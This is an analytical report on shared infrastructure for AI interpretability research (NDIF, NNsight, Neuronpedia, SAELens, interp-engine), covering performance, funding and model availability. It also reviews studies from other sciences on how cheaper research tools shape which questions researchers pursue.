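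NNsight can test the graph before sending it, using stand-in values that have a shape but no content. This catches errors such as adding two lists of different lengths. NNsight then writes the graph out as text and sends it to NDIF, which queues it for the right model, already loaded in memory. NDIF attaches hooks at the places the graph specifies and runs the prompt. When the computation reaches the final matrix of the layer-16 MLP, the hook sets the three neurons to 10, and the model continues from there. NDIF deletes each intermediate value after the last step that uses it. It sends back to the laptop only the values marked with `save()`, which here are the model's scores for every possible next token.

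Users can also combine several runs into one request, so that results pass from one run to the next without first returning to the user's computer. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give example code that trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, on Llama 3.1 70B. The server keeps the adapter's weights during training and returns them at the end.

In June 2025, NDIF (2025) pre-released NNsight 0.5, which drops the placeholders and accepts any code inside the block. Users still work the same way. NDIF's *The Fabric* recommends that they develop a method on a small model locally, then run the same code on a large one remotely.

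### Many users, one loaded model

Llama 3.1 405B shows how much a hosted service can save. At two bytes per weight, it needs

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB

A common type of data-centre graphics card has 80 GB of memory, so the 810 GB of weights alone need at least eleven cards. The activations and the researcher's own calculations need more memory. Machines usually hold four or eight of these cards, so a team would have to split the model over at least two machines and make its experiment work with the split.

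When NDIF runs a model across several GPUs, each GPU holds a slice of the model's parameters, and sometimes only a slice of an activation. NDIF gathers the slices into the full activation before running the researcher's code and splits it again afterwards, so the code can treat the activation as if it were all in one place.

On an ordinary university cluster, a researcher reserves whole machines and loads a private copy of the model. The machines may sit idle while the researcher looks at the results. NDIF instead lets many people run experiments on one loaded copy, which its builders call co-tenancy. Co-tenancy is safe only if one user's changes can't affect another's results. In NDIF, changes apply only to the request that contains them, and anyone who edits parameters works on a copy. Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, lets researchers run arbitrary code on the model, so each researcher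 needs a separate copy.

That comparison may now be out of date. An intervention graph made only of known operations is easier to check than arbitrary code. If NDIF's servers now accept everything that NNsight 0.5 allows, they need some other protection against faulty or malicious requests.

Users who share a model may also have to wait for one another. The version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested ran the model separately for each request, so users took turns. They simulated one to 100 simultaneous users of Llama 3.1 8B, each requesting the output of one layer on a prompt of at most 24 tokens. The median response time rose roughly in line with the number of users, and response times became less predictable. The team planned to combine requests into a single run, which would help with short experiments like these.

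### When remote access saves time

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured speed using activation patching, a common experiment that copies activations from one run of a model into another. One of their examples uses the prompts "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". Copying the layer-5 activation from the end of "Colosseum" to the end of "Louvre" changes the model's answer to the Louvre prompt from Paris to Rome.

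The timings, in seconds, are for patching a batch of 32 prompts, first on a cluster machine with four H100 graphics cards and then through NDIF. OPT is an older family of open-weight models from Meta.

| Model | Loading, cluster | Setup, NDIF | Patching, cluster | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT 6.7B | 3.47 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
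| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

The paper reports that remote execution is faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more. This can be true only if the total includes loading time, because patching was slower through NDIF for every model tested. With Llama 3.1 70B, NDIF saves about 43 seconds of loading once and loses about 0.4 seconds on each batch. A researcher who already has the four H100s would therefore finish sooner by using them for any session of more than about 115 batches. Most small teams don't have four H100s, but the delay through NDIF is small enough for them to work with.

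The other comparison was with Petals, a service in which volunteers' computers each hold a few layers of a model and pass activations along a chain. NDIF and Petals were about equally fast at ordinary text processing. NDIF was much faster at activation patching, because Petals can't run a researcher's code on its servers. It has to send the activations to the researcher's machine, which changes them and sends them back.

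A rough calculation shows why this is slow. An activation in Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 numbers, which take up about 16 KB at two bytes each. For 32 prompts of 20 tokens, one layer's activations come to about 10 MB. The network in the Petals test carried about 60 MB per second, so each trip would take nearly 0.2 seconds. NDIF users can have the same problem if they save too much. Downloading the activations from all 80 layers would take about 14 seconds, several times as long as the experiment. It is usually better to compute a summary on the server, such as the difference between the scores of two answers, and save only that.

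### What Neuronpedia and its related tools take over

Besides access to activations, someone who works with SAEs needs the SAE itself, examples of text that activate each feature, and a way to search through them. Neuronpedia provides these in a web browser. Its collection for the Gemma 3 models alone has over 64 million features, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). Visitors can also steer some models by turning features up or down, which lets them try an idea before writing any code.

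This convenience can lag behind a release. At the end of January 2026, nearly six weeks after Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, Neuronpedia was still uploading labels and example texts for some of the models. People who relied on the website had to wait, though anyone who could load the SAEs themselves could start at once. The lag was shorter for natural language autoencoders, a newer method, which Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced on 17 May 2026, ten days after Anthropic published it.

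SAELens comes from the same organisation, Decode Research, and David Chanin leads its development. It has code for training and loading several types of SAE, including the JumpReLU and Matryoshka types in the two Gemma Scope suites, so a small team does not need to write its own training program. It can also train small SAEs on synthetic data, where the researcher knows the right answer in advance and can check whether the SAE finds it. However, a fault in the loader, such as the missing settings for Llama 3.1, can affect many studies at once.

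Anthropic's circuit-tracer uses transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how one feature leads to another. It removes minor links to make the graphs easier to read. The library used to work only with selected models. Since version 0.3.1, it can use NNsight to run any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library if the user writes a short map of the model's parts. It still needs transcoders for that model, and training those is much harder than writing the map.

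These tools build on one another. In January 2026 Neuronpedia was using NNsight to run several models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B, and another library, nnterp, to find the same points in different models. By August it had its own replacement, which Lin (2026) describes in *Introducing: interp-engine*. The library now runs all of Neuronpedia's public tools, and anyone can download it. It has 34 standard hook points and builds on vLLM, software that companies use to serve models to many users quickly. Lin reports over 40 times the throughput of plain Transformers on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large open-weight model, and about a sevenfold gain in a demonstration of the Jacobian lens on the same model. Both figures come from the builder, and neither compares interp-engine with NNsight.

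Interp-engine also has a calculator that may be as useful to a small team as its speed. The researcher enters the name of a model and the activations they want, and the calculator suggests the smallest graphics card that will work. Without it, people often learn that a card is too small by renting it and running out of memory. Lin also compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models, found errors in some of the other tools, and helped fix them. Researchers who had relied on just one of the faulty tools would have had little reason to suspect a problem, so competing libraries provide a check on each other even though they duplicate a lot of work.

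### Who pays and who maintains

NDIF has by far the most secure funding of these projects. In NSF News, the US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for NDIF. HigherGov, a database of US government awards, lists a four-year term starting in May 2024 and, as of October 2025, showed $6.2 million as committed. When the grant ends in 2028, NDIF will need a renewal or another funder.

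The National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois provides NDIF's computers, and a network of 63 universities and colleges helps with training and outreach. NDIF lists five professors, three software engineers and an outreach manager on its team. A service like this needs permanent engineers because someone has to deal with failed machines and new models every week.

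TransformerLens has had much less funding. Its developers raised money for version 3 on Manifund, a website where donors support small projects. They asked for $10,000 to pay Meyer, then the maintainer, for two months, and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000, or one three-hundredth of NDIF's grant, would have paid for Meyer's work until the end of 2025. Nanda suggested that Meyer apply and paid for the two months. Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year. One supporter wrote that over 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens, including some from well-known safety organisations such as Redwood Research.

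Meyer then needed to step back, and Larson took over as primary maintainer in February 2026. The handover went well, and version 3.0 came out two months later. But the handover depended on Meyer having a capable former colleague with the time and interest to do the job, so the next one may not be as easy.

Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia and SAELens, takes donations through Ashgro, which handles money for charitable projects. According to the *Decode* donation page, Neuronpedia's code and data are free to reuse. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) announced the release of the code and 4 TB of data. If the website closed, researchers could therefore recover much of its content, though someone would have to pay for a new server.

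Open code also gives users some protection against changes. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the next major version will remove the old loader. Code from earlier papers will then stop working with the latest release, but people can still install an old version. Users of a hosted service, however, have to use the version on the server. When NDIF moved its hosted models to NNsight 0.4 in early 2025, for example, everyone who used them had to switch too.

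### Which models a service offers

In June 2026, NDIF's front page featured four models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, marked "hot" (presumably loaded and ready), and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, marked "warm". In April, NDIF had also advertised OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J 6B and the image generator FLUX.1 Schnell. The Llama 3.1 models date from July 2024 and DeepSeek R1 from January 2025, so a team that sticks to the featured language models will mostly study old models.

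A hosting decision can also support a particular line of research. In February 2025, researchers from several laboratories launched ARBOR, an open collaboration on how reasoning models work. On the same day, NDIF announced that it was hosting two smaller models from the DeepSeek R1 family and invited people to use them for the project. The organisers already wanted to study reasoning models, but the hosting made it easier for others to join in and made those two models the obvious ones to use.

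NDIF reports more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight, and users at more than 100 universities and laboratories. It is unclear how much of this use involved the hosted service, because NNsight also runs on people's own machines. A paper that used NNsight to study GPT-2 on a laptop, for example, would count towards the total.

Access also depends on where researchers work. Anyone can install NNsight, and NDIF's *Get Started* page offers a free key and describes its hosted models as open for public use. But *The Fabric* says the NSF-funded computers are for educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US-affiliated collaborator. In 2025, researchers at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany piloted a European counterpart, eDIF, which also runs NNsight code.

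If a service drops a model, the consequences depend mainly on the model's size. A researcher who loses access to Llama 3.1 8B can download the weights, remove `remote=True` from the code and carry on with a single graphics card. The same code would work for the 405B model, and NDIF's server software is free to install, but the researcher would need those eleven cards. A team repeating the study years later would have the same problem. For work on the largest models, it therefore makes sense to save the important activations while the service still offers the model, even though downloads are slow.

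On-demand loading reduces this problem. In September 2025, NDIF announced that a future release would let users load any model from Hugging Face, and invited researchers to test this capability. By April 2026, its website was offering on-demand loading, including for checkpoints. A researcher could use this to follow a feature through the training of a Pythia model without storing terabytes of weights. It also means NDIF's staff no longer have to predict which models people will want.

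Memory still limits which models the service can offer at once. NDIF uses one machine with eight H200 graphics cards and six machines with four smaller cards each. According to NCSA's *Delta* page, each H200 has 141 GB, or 1,128 GB in total. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB of that, leaving 318 GB. DeepSeek R1 needs at least 671 GB even at one byte per weight, so the H200 machine can't hold both. A team that wants Llama may therefore have to wait while another team uses DeepSeek R1.

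On-demand loading also brings back some of the delay that NDIF was meant to remove. The cluster used in the 2024 tests took 44 seconds to load Llama 3.1 70B, which is 140 GB. At the same speed, the 405B model would take a little over four minutes. That wait is tolerable, and anyone who uses the model soon after the first user avoids it.

Researchers still cannot use this interface to study the internals of models with private weights. Bau proposed that companies offer closed models through the same interface, so outsiders could study the activations without receiving the weights. The service would limit how much data users could download, so that even all of them together would need many months or years to copy the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also urge companies to adopt this approach. Such access would be valuable for alignment research because many of the most capable models are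 closed, but the companies would have to agree to provide it.

On-demand loading should make small teams less likely to choose an open-weight model just because a service already hosts it. It helps less with studies that depend on ready-made SAEs, because those studies must still use models that have them.

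## Theory and evidence from other sciences on shared research tools

Economists and historians of science make two opposing predictions about what happens when an expensive research tool becomes cheap. One is that more people will use it and ask questions its makers would never have asked. The other is that researchers will drift towards the questions the tool makes easy to study and neglect the rest. The same release can have both effects, and which is stronger depends on who gains access, how evenly the tool covers the field, and what its users would otherwise have done.

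### Why cheaper access should widen research

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) gives the hopeful prediction a formal basis. It models research as a chain of stages. Success at one stage gives the next researcher a more refined idea, and only the last stage produces something to sell. At any stage, a scientist can follow a practical strategy, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative that does not advance the chain. The scientist prefers the practical strategy with probability α, and having to work on the less appealing strategy reduces their enjoyment by z.

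A university pays the standard wage R and lets the scientist choose. A company always gets the practical strategy but has to pay (1 − α)z on top of R, because scientists want compensation for giving up their freedom. At the last stage before a product worth V, the expected returns are:

university: αpV − R

company: pV − R − (1 − α)z

The company does better when pV is greater than z. At earlier stages the prize is smaller than V because several uncertain steps remain, so academic freedom is more likely to be the better arrangement.

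That result holds even if the alternative strategy is worthless. In practice, the alternative sometimes opens a new line of research. But a scientist with a hunch about somebody else's engineered mouse can test it only if they can get the mouse. Murray and colleagues therefore expect openness to bring in new people and start new lines of research, as well as speed up existing work.

In their model, openness also shifts some of the return on a tool from its maker to its users, which could discourage people from making tools, but it helps the maker find someone who will develop the tool further. The discouragement is probably small for the artifacts in earlier sections, since Google DeepMind and Anthropic chose to give theirs away. The argument about freedom applies better to these artifacts. A company's interpretability team has to consider what the company needs, while a university researcher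 with the same SAEs can spend months on the two Serbian alphabets.

### How a free tool can leave a field worse off

An invented example shows the opposite effect. Suppose 20 teams have six months each. A project on question A is worth 3 to the field and takes six months, or two with a new release, but there are only 30 distinct A projects. A project on question B is worth 8 and takes six months either way, and there are plenty of B projects.

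Before the release, every team chooses B, and the field gains 20 × 8 = 160. After it, a team can finish three A projects in the same six months, which earns it 9 instead of 8. If all the teams switch, they finish 60 projects, but half of these repeat another team's work. The field then gains only 30 × 3 = 90, which is 70 less than before, even though each team chose the better option for itself.

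Now suppose that B takes twelve months. No team could have finished a B project, so before the release each team does one A project and the field gains 60. The release raises this to 90. Teams use the release in the same way in both versions, so a count of papers that use it would be the same. The release does harm only in the earlier version, because there it displaces B projects that teams could have finished.

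The loss in the first version also depends on teams getting full credit for repeating each other's work. If they share the credit for the 30 projects instead, 11 teams on A can expect about 8.2 each, but a twelfth would bring the average down to 7.5, less than the 8 available from B. Eleven teams would therefore choose A and nine would stay with B, for a total of 90 + 72 = 162. A broader tool that cut B to three months as well would also avoid the loss, because every team could finish two B projects.

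| Case | What the 20 teams do | Value to the field |
|---|---|---|
| B takes six months, no release | 20 B projects | 160 |
| B takes six months, release helps only A, full credit for duplicates | 60 A projects, 30 distinct | 90 |
| B takes six months, release helps only A, shared credit | 11 teams on A, 9 on B | 162 |
| Release cuts A to two months and B to three | 40 B projects | 320 |
| B takes twelve months, no release | 20 A projects | 60 |
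| B takes twelve months, release helps only A | 60 A projects, 30 distinct | 90 |

The example undervalues duplicates, which have some value as a check on the first result. It also assumes that everyone knows what each project is worth. Nobody knows this for alignment research, so the numbers can't be filled in. Researchers can look for evidence on the conditions: whether users had a feasible alternative, how much they repeat each other's work, and how much of the field the tool serves.

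### Neural networks and the hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is the best-known argument in AI that tools determine which ideas succeed. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but training needs enormous numbers of matrix multiplications, and ordinary processors were bad at these because all their data had to pass through a single channel to memory. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited rule-based systems but made neural networks awkward to write. In the 2000s, researchers began to use graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once. A Google project in 2012 used 16,000 processor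 cores to learn to classify cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

This history supports both predictions. The tools of the 1980s held neural networks back, and a tool that companies had developed for video games and film animation later revived them. A tool can have much wider uses than its builders intended, so the planned uses of an SAE suite are a poor guide to its eventual effect.

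Hooker worries that chips designed specifically for neural networks will make unusual ideas more expensive to try. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips and Google's TPUs. This put capsule networks at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that the field lost anything, since they might have disappointed on any hardware. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded with different tools. Her historical cases have a related weakness, since people remember neural networks as unjustly neglected only because they eventually worked.

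Two other papers accept the basic claim but draw different lessons. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) says the lottery can also help, because concentrating on whatever runs well can speed up progress. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers influence hardware too, and recommends that they write algorithms for machines that aren't yet widely available, to give manufacturers a reason to build them. Researchers influence artifacts in the same way, as when the surge of work with SAEs led to Gemma Scope 2.

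### Whether small teams do a different kind of research

Diverting small teams would be more costly if they tend to open up directions that large ones miss. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, found such a tendency in more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Their measure looks at what later papers cite. If a paper changes the direction of its field, later authors should cite it without also citing the older work it drew on. If it extends existing work, they should cite both. The measure is

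D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, b the number that cite both it and its references, and c the number that cite only its references. A paper with a = 60, b = 20 and c = 20 scores 0.4. The highest possible score is 1 and the lowest is −1.

Scores fell as teams grew. Differences in topic and research design explained only a small part of the decline, and most of it remained when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams. This makes it less likely that the decline occurs simply because small teams attract more original people.

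Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argue in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) that reference lists have grown longer over time, which pushes the disruption index, D, towards zero whatever the papers contain. Teams have also grown, so a comparison of team size and D can reflect two unrelated trends. Comparing papers from the same year would reduce this problem, but D would still depend on citation habits.

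D would also class much research based on shared artifacts as development simply because the researchers credit their tools. If someone used Gemma Scope to discover something surprising about how models represent lies, people following up the discovery would probably use Gemma Scope too, and cite both it and the paper that reported the discovery. Every paper that cites both counts towards b and lowers the score, however original the discovery was.

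Wu, Wang and Evans also define "small" differently, by number of authors, so a team of three at Google with a thousand TPUs would count as small. Their result gives some reason to value what small groups choose to do when left alone, but little evidence about groups with little computing power.

### Studies of cheaper access

The closest thing to a controlled test of access to research tools comes from mouse genetics. In the 1990s, DuPont controlled the licensing of two patented types of engineered mouse. Cre-lox mice let researchers switch off a chosen gene in particular tissues, and OncoMice are prone to cancer. DuPont's terms for academics were strict until late in the decade, when it made two agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that gave academics free licences. DuPont also dropped its claims on their discoveries, and the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit repository, began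 to supply the mice.

Each type of engineered mouse has a paper that first described it, and researchers who use the mouse normally cite that paper. Murray and colleagues tracked citations to more than 2,000 of these papers. The agreements affected about 10% of them, and the study compared the change in citations to those papers with the change for the rest. This comparison removes any trend common to all mouse research. Hardly anyone had anticipated the agreements, so researchers are unlikely to have changed their plans in advance.

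Citations to the affected papers rose significantly, mostly from researchers or institutions that had not cited the paper before. The citing articles also appeared in a wider range of journals and had many more keywords not previously linked to that mouse. Cre-lox mice had been very hard to obtain, and their increase was in basic research. OncoMice had been available, but each step towards an application needed a separate licence, and applied research with them increased too. This match between the old restrictions and the new research makes the study's explanation more convincing. The published version, by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues (2016), adds that openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. Such a reduction was the main drawback predicted by the theory.

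The design can't detect whether researchers were diverted from other work, because it follows mice rather than people. A laboratory that took up a Cre-lox mouse in 2000 may have dropped a zebrafish project to do so, and the study would record only the gain. A keyword that is new for a particular mouse may also be an old topic in science as a whole.

Furman and Stern, in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011), studied biological resource centres, which store cell lines and other living materials and send them out on request. Important materials are more likely to end up in a centre, so a simple comparison of papers with and without deposited materials would exaggerate the centres' effect on citations. Furman and Stern therefore used collections that moved to a centre for reasons unrelated to their scientific promise. After the move, citations to the associated papers rose relative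 to citations to similar papers.

A resource centre makes materials cheaper and also checks that cell lines are correctly labelled, so that two laboratories ordering the same line study the same thing. Stern told MIT News that such institutions make later results more precise as well as less costly. Neuronpedia and the shared libraries have a similar role, although the wrong feature labels and faulty SAE loader described in earlier sections suggest that their checks are less thorough. Like the mouse study, this one measures how much research follows from a tool but not what its users gave up.

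### Landsat and the arrival of newcomers

Landsat is a US satellite programme that has photographed the Earth since 1972. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) studied what happened when its images became cheaper in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*. A private company ran the programme from 1985 to 1995, charged $4,400 per image and banned users from sharing. When the government took it back, the price fell to $2,500 and scientists could share images for free. A typical study needed about six images, so the cost of its images fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had them. According to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*, the images only became free in 2008, so the 2020 study measures the effect of a partial opening.

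The researchers collected about 24,000 papers by over 34,000 authors and used software to identify the places each paper studied. To separate the effect of access from general growth, they relied on the fact that clouds and technical faults had left some parts of the world with fewer good images. They divided the Earth into blocks of about 115 by 115 miles, the area of one image, and split them by the number of good images in 1985. Cheaper access should matter more where more good images exist. Publications on well-covered blocks increased much more than those on poorly covered ones, by a factor of about three. The chance that a block had any publication in a given year rose by about half. Both increases are from low levels, as the average block had only 0.15 publications a year.

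Researchers from lower-ranked universities and poorer countries gained most. Those without any earlier Landsat papers introduced 3,982 new study locations after 1995, compared with 1,965 for teams that included an experienced user. Newcomers published more papers, and each paper was also 15% more likely to cover a new place. They tended to work close to home. Outside the United States, their new locations were an average of 3,196 km away from them, but 5,799 km away from experienced users.

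The range of topics also broadened. Newcomers' abstracts averaged 2.49 words that were new to the Landsat literature, compared with 1.73 for experienced users. New words can be noise, so the researchers checked whether they formed related groups. One group was about a freshwater snail called *Oncomelania* and the disease it spreads, which Chinese researchers studied in Sichuan and Western users of the same satellite might never have considered.

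This is the best evidence that access changes which questions people ask. It is weaker than the evidence on the number of papers, because the researchers call their estimates for study locations descriptive rather than causal. The main result holds without the Chinese blocks, but China's science was growing rapidly in those years for many reasons, so the snail research might have begun anyway.

The study is also evidence that uneven image coverage affects where research is done. Its method works only because extra research went disproportionately to the places with the most images. The location of Landsat research after 1995 therefore depended partly on where the sky had been clear before 1985. The poorly covered blocks did not necessarily lose research, since the total was growing and the comparison measures only the difference between the two groups.

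### Why a good result can stop people searching

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) examines when information about one promising option makes a group's search worse. This happens in an example where five researchers choose among five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. The researchers choose in two rounds, and everyone learns the results of the first before choosing again. Researchers who pick the same project each receive its full value.

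With no information at the start, the researchers spread out over all five projects, and in the second round they all take the best one. The chance of finding at least one project worth 15 is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

and the group can expect a total of about 73.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. A researcher who takes it twice gets 12. One who tries an unknown project can expect 3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second, or 11.4 in total, so everyone takes the known project. The group's total is 60, and nobody finds a project worth 15. Trying an unknown project would lower a researcher's expected first-round result by 2.4 but raise the expected second-round result of each of the five researchers by 1.8. Nobody tries one because four-fifths of that benefit goes to other people.

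The effect occurs only when the known project is a middling discovery. If the project is worthless, people ignore it, and if it is worth 15, there is nothing better to find. The chance of a major discovery also has to be moderate. If the chance is very high, people explore for their own benefit, and if it is very low, exploring isn't worthwhile even for the group.

The researchers tested this on 180 people in Vienna in December 2024. Participants searched five mountains for gems in groups of five, playing 20 rounds each, for a total of 720 rounds. When the game revealed a medium-value gem at the start, the share of the other mountains that groups explored was 38.6 percentage points lower than with no information, and they were 56% less likely to find the most valuable gem. Their earnings fell by only about 5%, because the medium gem was a decent reward. Judging a release by its average output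 can therefore be misleading, because a field can produce nearly as much of value as before while making far fewer important discoveries.

Competition weakened the effect. In one version, a gem lost its value if more than three players chose it. Revealing the medium gem then no longer reduced earnings, and exploration fell by about 20 points. When only one player could profit from each gem, the information made no significant difference. Science seems closer to the first version of the game, because Hoelzemann and colleagues cite a finding that follow-up projects receive about 79% as many citations as similar projects that came first.

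### Genes, mice and slow discoveries

The same group looked for this pattern in the search for genes that cause disease. Tangier disease is a rare condition that leaves people with hardly any HDL cholesterol. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1 and focused on it for years. They didn't identify the real cause, a different gene called ABCA1, until 1999. Early research on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, produced only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991, eight years before ABCA1, although the two diseases had a similar number of publications.

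To see if this was typical, the researchers used DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence for each link between a gene and a disease. Diseases whose best lead before 2000 was of medium value were less likely to have a breakthrough afterwards than diseases with only weak leads, and took longer to reach one. After a medium-value discovery, the number of new genes that scientists tried each year fell by 24% relative to the average, with no sign of a decline beforehand. The delay occurred mainly in diseases with few investigators, as the model predicts.

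The size of the effect is unclear. The abstract of the June 2025 revision of this working paper gives a drop of 16 percentage points in the chance of a breakthrough, but the regression in the main text gives 11. The average delay is 2.8 years in the introduction and 1.7 in the results, and the number of diseases is 3,864 in one place and 5,519 in another.

Diseases with a medium-value lead might also be harder to study, so the researchers separated the two effects by looking at which human genes have a counterpart in mice. Many do, which makes them cheaper to study, and these genes appear in publications 2.6 years earlier on average. For some diseases, an unusually large share of the genes with mouse counterparts happen to be medium-value leads. Tangier disease has 27 candidate genes with mouse counterparts, of which seven are medium-value, while Gardner syndrome has only two out of 23. Researchers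 who start with the convenient genes are therefore more likely to be drawn to a medium-value lead in Tangier disease than in Gardner syndrome. Using only this source of variation, the researchers again found fewer breakthroughs and longer delays.

The mouse result is more relevant to shared artifacts than the laboratory game, in which people learn how valuable a project is. Gemma Scope makes some questions easier to study, as the mouse does for some genes, but it doesn't show how valuable those questions are. In the genetic data, people started with genes that were convenient to study, and what they found influenced how long they continued. An SAE suite could lead to the same pattern if it quickly gives a team moderately interesting results.

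However, the scores summarise evidence accumulated over decades, so researchers in 2000 couldn't have seen them. The scores also depend on how much attention a gene has received. An important gene that nobody has examined will have a low score, and one that many people have examined has had more chances to get a high score. The mouse comparison doesn't remove this problem, because the same scores determine which of the convenient genes count as medium-value. Hoelzemann and colleagues repeated the analysis only on diseases that had a strong lead by 2019, to exclude diseases with nothing to find. The delay remained, but the total amount of exploration no longer differed.

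### Proteins, drug compounds and datasets

Edwards, Isserlin and colleagues (2011), in *Too many roads not taken*, found that over 75% of research on human proteins still concerned the 10% known before the human genome was mapped. They blame this partly on a lack of tools. Research on nuclear receptors, a family of proteins that switch genes on and off, was concentrated on those with a good chemical probe, a compound that acts on one protein and little else. This fits the streetlight prediction, but chemists also prefer to make probes for proteins that people already want to study, and a comparison at one point in time can't separate the two explanations.

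Tool builders can aim a release at the neglected parts of a field, as one partnership did for kinases, another large family of proteins. According to BioCentury's *Old PKIS, new probes* (2015), humans have more than 500 kinases, but drug developers were actively pursuing fewer than 100, again for lack of probes. The partnership, led by the Structural Genomics Consortium, collected kinase inhibitors that drug companies had published and then abandoned, tested them, and shared the results to find probes for the neglected kinases. The lack of probes was probably only part of the problem, because any company takes less risk with a protein that a successful drug already targets.

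AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has much more even coverage. Its public database has predictions for over 200 million proteins, including many that nobody had examined in a laboratory, though the predictions are less useful for proteins without a stable shape. Hoelzemann and colleagues mention AlphaFold as a tool that could support discovery beyond well-studied areas, but they don't test this. A test would need to measure whether little-studied proteins gained a larger share of research after the release. Finding that AlphaFold's users studied unusual proteins wouldn't be enough, because people who already wanted to study such proteins had the most reason to use it.

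The nearest parallel inside AI is the benchmark dataset, which researchers use to train and compare models. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) traced dataset use in machine-learning papers from 2015 to 2020. Research became concentrated on fewer datasets in most areas, though language research was an exception. Many papers used datasets created for a different task, and more than half of all uses involved datasets from twelve institutions.

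Heavy use of a few datasets helps researchers compare methods, since they can do so only by testing them on the same thing. It becomes a problem if the shared dataset poorly represents the task people care about, as borrowed datasets may. The study doesn't show that researchers would have chosen different problems if other datasets had been available. A count of the models used in interpretability papers would have the same limitation.

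### What differs in interpretability

Human genes don't change while people study them, and a satellite image from 1985 is still useful twenty years later. Language models go out of date much faster. The second Gemma Scope release came less than 17 months after the first and covers a different generation of models. Hooker reports that a new chip makes economic sense only if its use will last more than three years.

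Releases are replaced quickly, which limits how long any one of them can keep researchers on the wrong questions. The search for the cause of Tangier disease went on for 17 years after the APOA1 finding, but a team that chose a mediocre question because Gemma 2 had good SAEs can choose again when the next model arrives. The benefits of a release also expire sooner, unless findings about the old model hold for new ones. Tools can also arrive later than the model they are for. Google published Gemma 3 in March 2025, nine months before Gemma Scope 2, so people who wanted a complete set of Google's SAEs had to keep studying the older model until then.

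Methods last longer than models. Researchers have carried SAEs, with their libraries, courses and habits, from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5. If uneven coverage has a lasting effect on interpretability, the cause is more likely to be the method than any particular suite, because a concept that an SAE represents badly in one model may be just as hard to see in the next.

Working outside the area a release covers also costs much less in alignment research than in most of these other sciences. Developing a next-generation chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million, by Hooker's figures, and only a space agency could have filled the gaps in Landsat's early coverage. A small team can train one SAE itself, so for questions that need only one, a release makes little possible that wasn't before and doesn't make the alternatives look very expensive. Both predictions should therefore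 be weaker for those questions and stronger for questions that need components at every layer of a large model.

These effects are harder to measure in AI alignment because the field moves so fast. The Landsat study had ten years of data from before the price change and ten from after. Newer models and methods arrive within months of an SAE release, so the Landsat comparison between blocks may be a better guide than the comparison between years. If researchers study the four layers per model that have the widest choice of Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries far more often than neighbouring layers, and don't favour the same depths in models without the suite, the SAEs are the most likely reason.

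## Which models and tools papers use, and what authors and builders say

Interpretability researchers mostly study models that are small, old or both. They may lack the hardware for larger models, want a model that already has good tools, or have a question that a small model suits better. Counting papers shows how common this is but rarely why, so the reasons researchers give are useful evidence, as is what builders encourage them to study.

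### A survey of 184 papers

In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the team behind NDIF, made the best-known count, which they used to argue that researchers needed a shared service for large models. They started with the 411 works cited in a recent survey of interpretability research. They removed works from before 2019, works without experiments on models, and works that studied only closed models, custom models or non-transformer architectures, which left 184 papers. For each paper, they recorded the largest open-weight model and its score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, where guessing scores about 25%.

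In 60.6% of the papers from February 2023 onwards, the largest model scored below 40%. Few papers studied models that scored 70% or more. The models in the papers also fell further behind developers' open-weight releases in size. The median open-weight release was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers in 2019–2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024.

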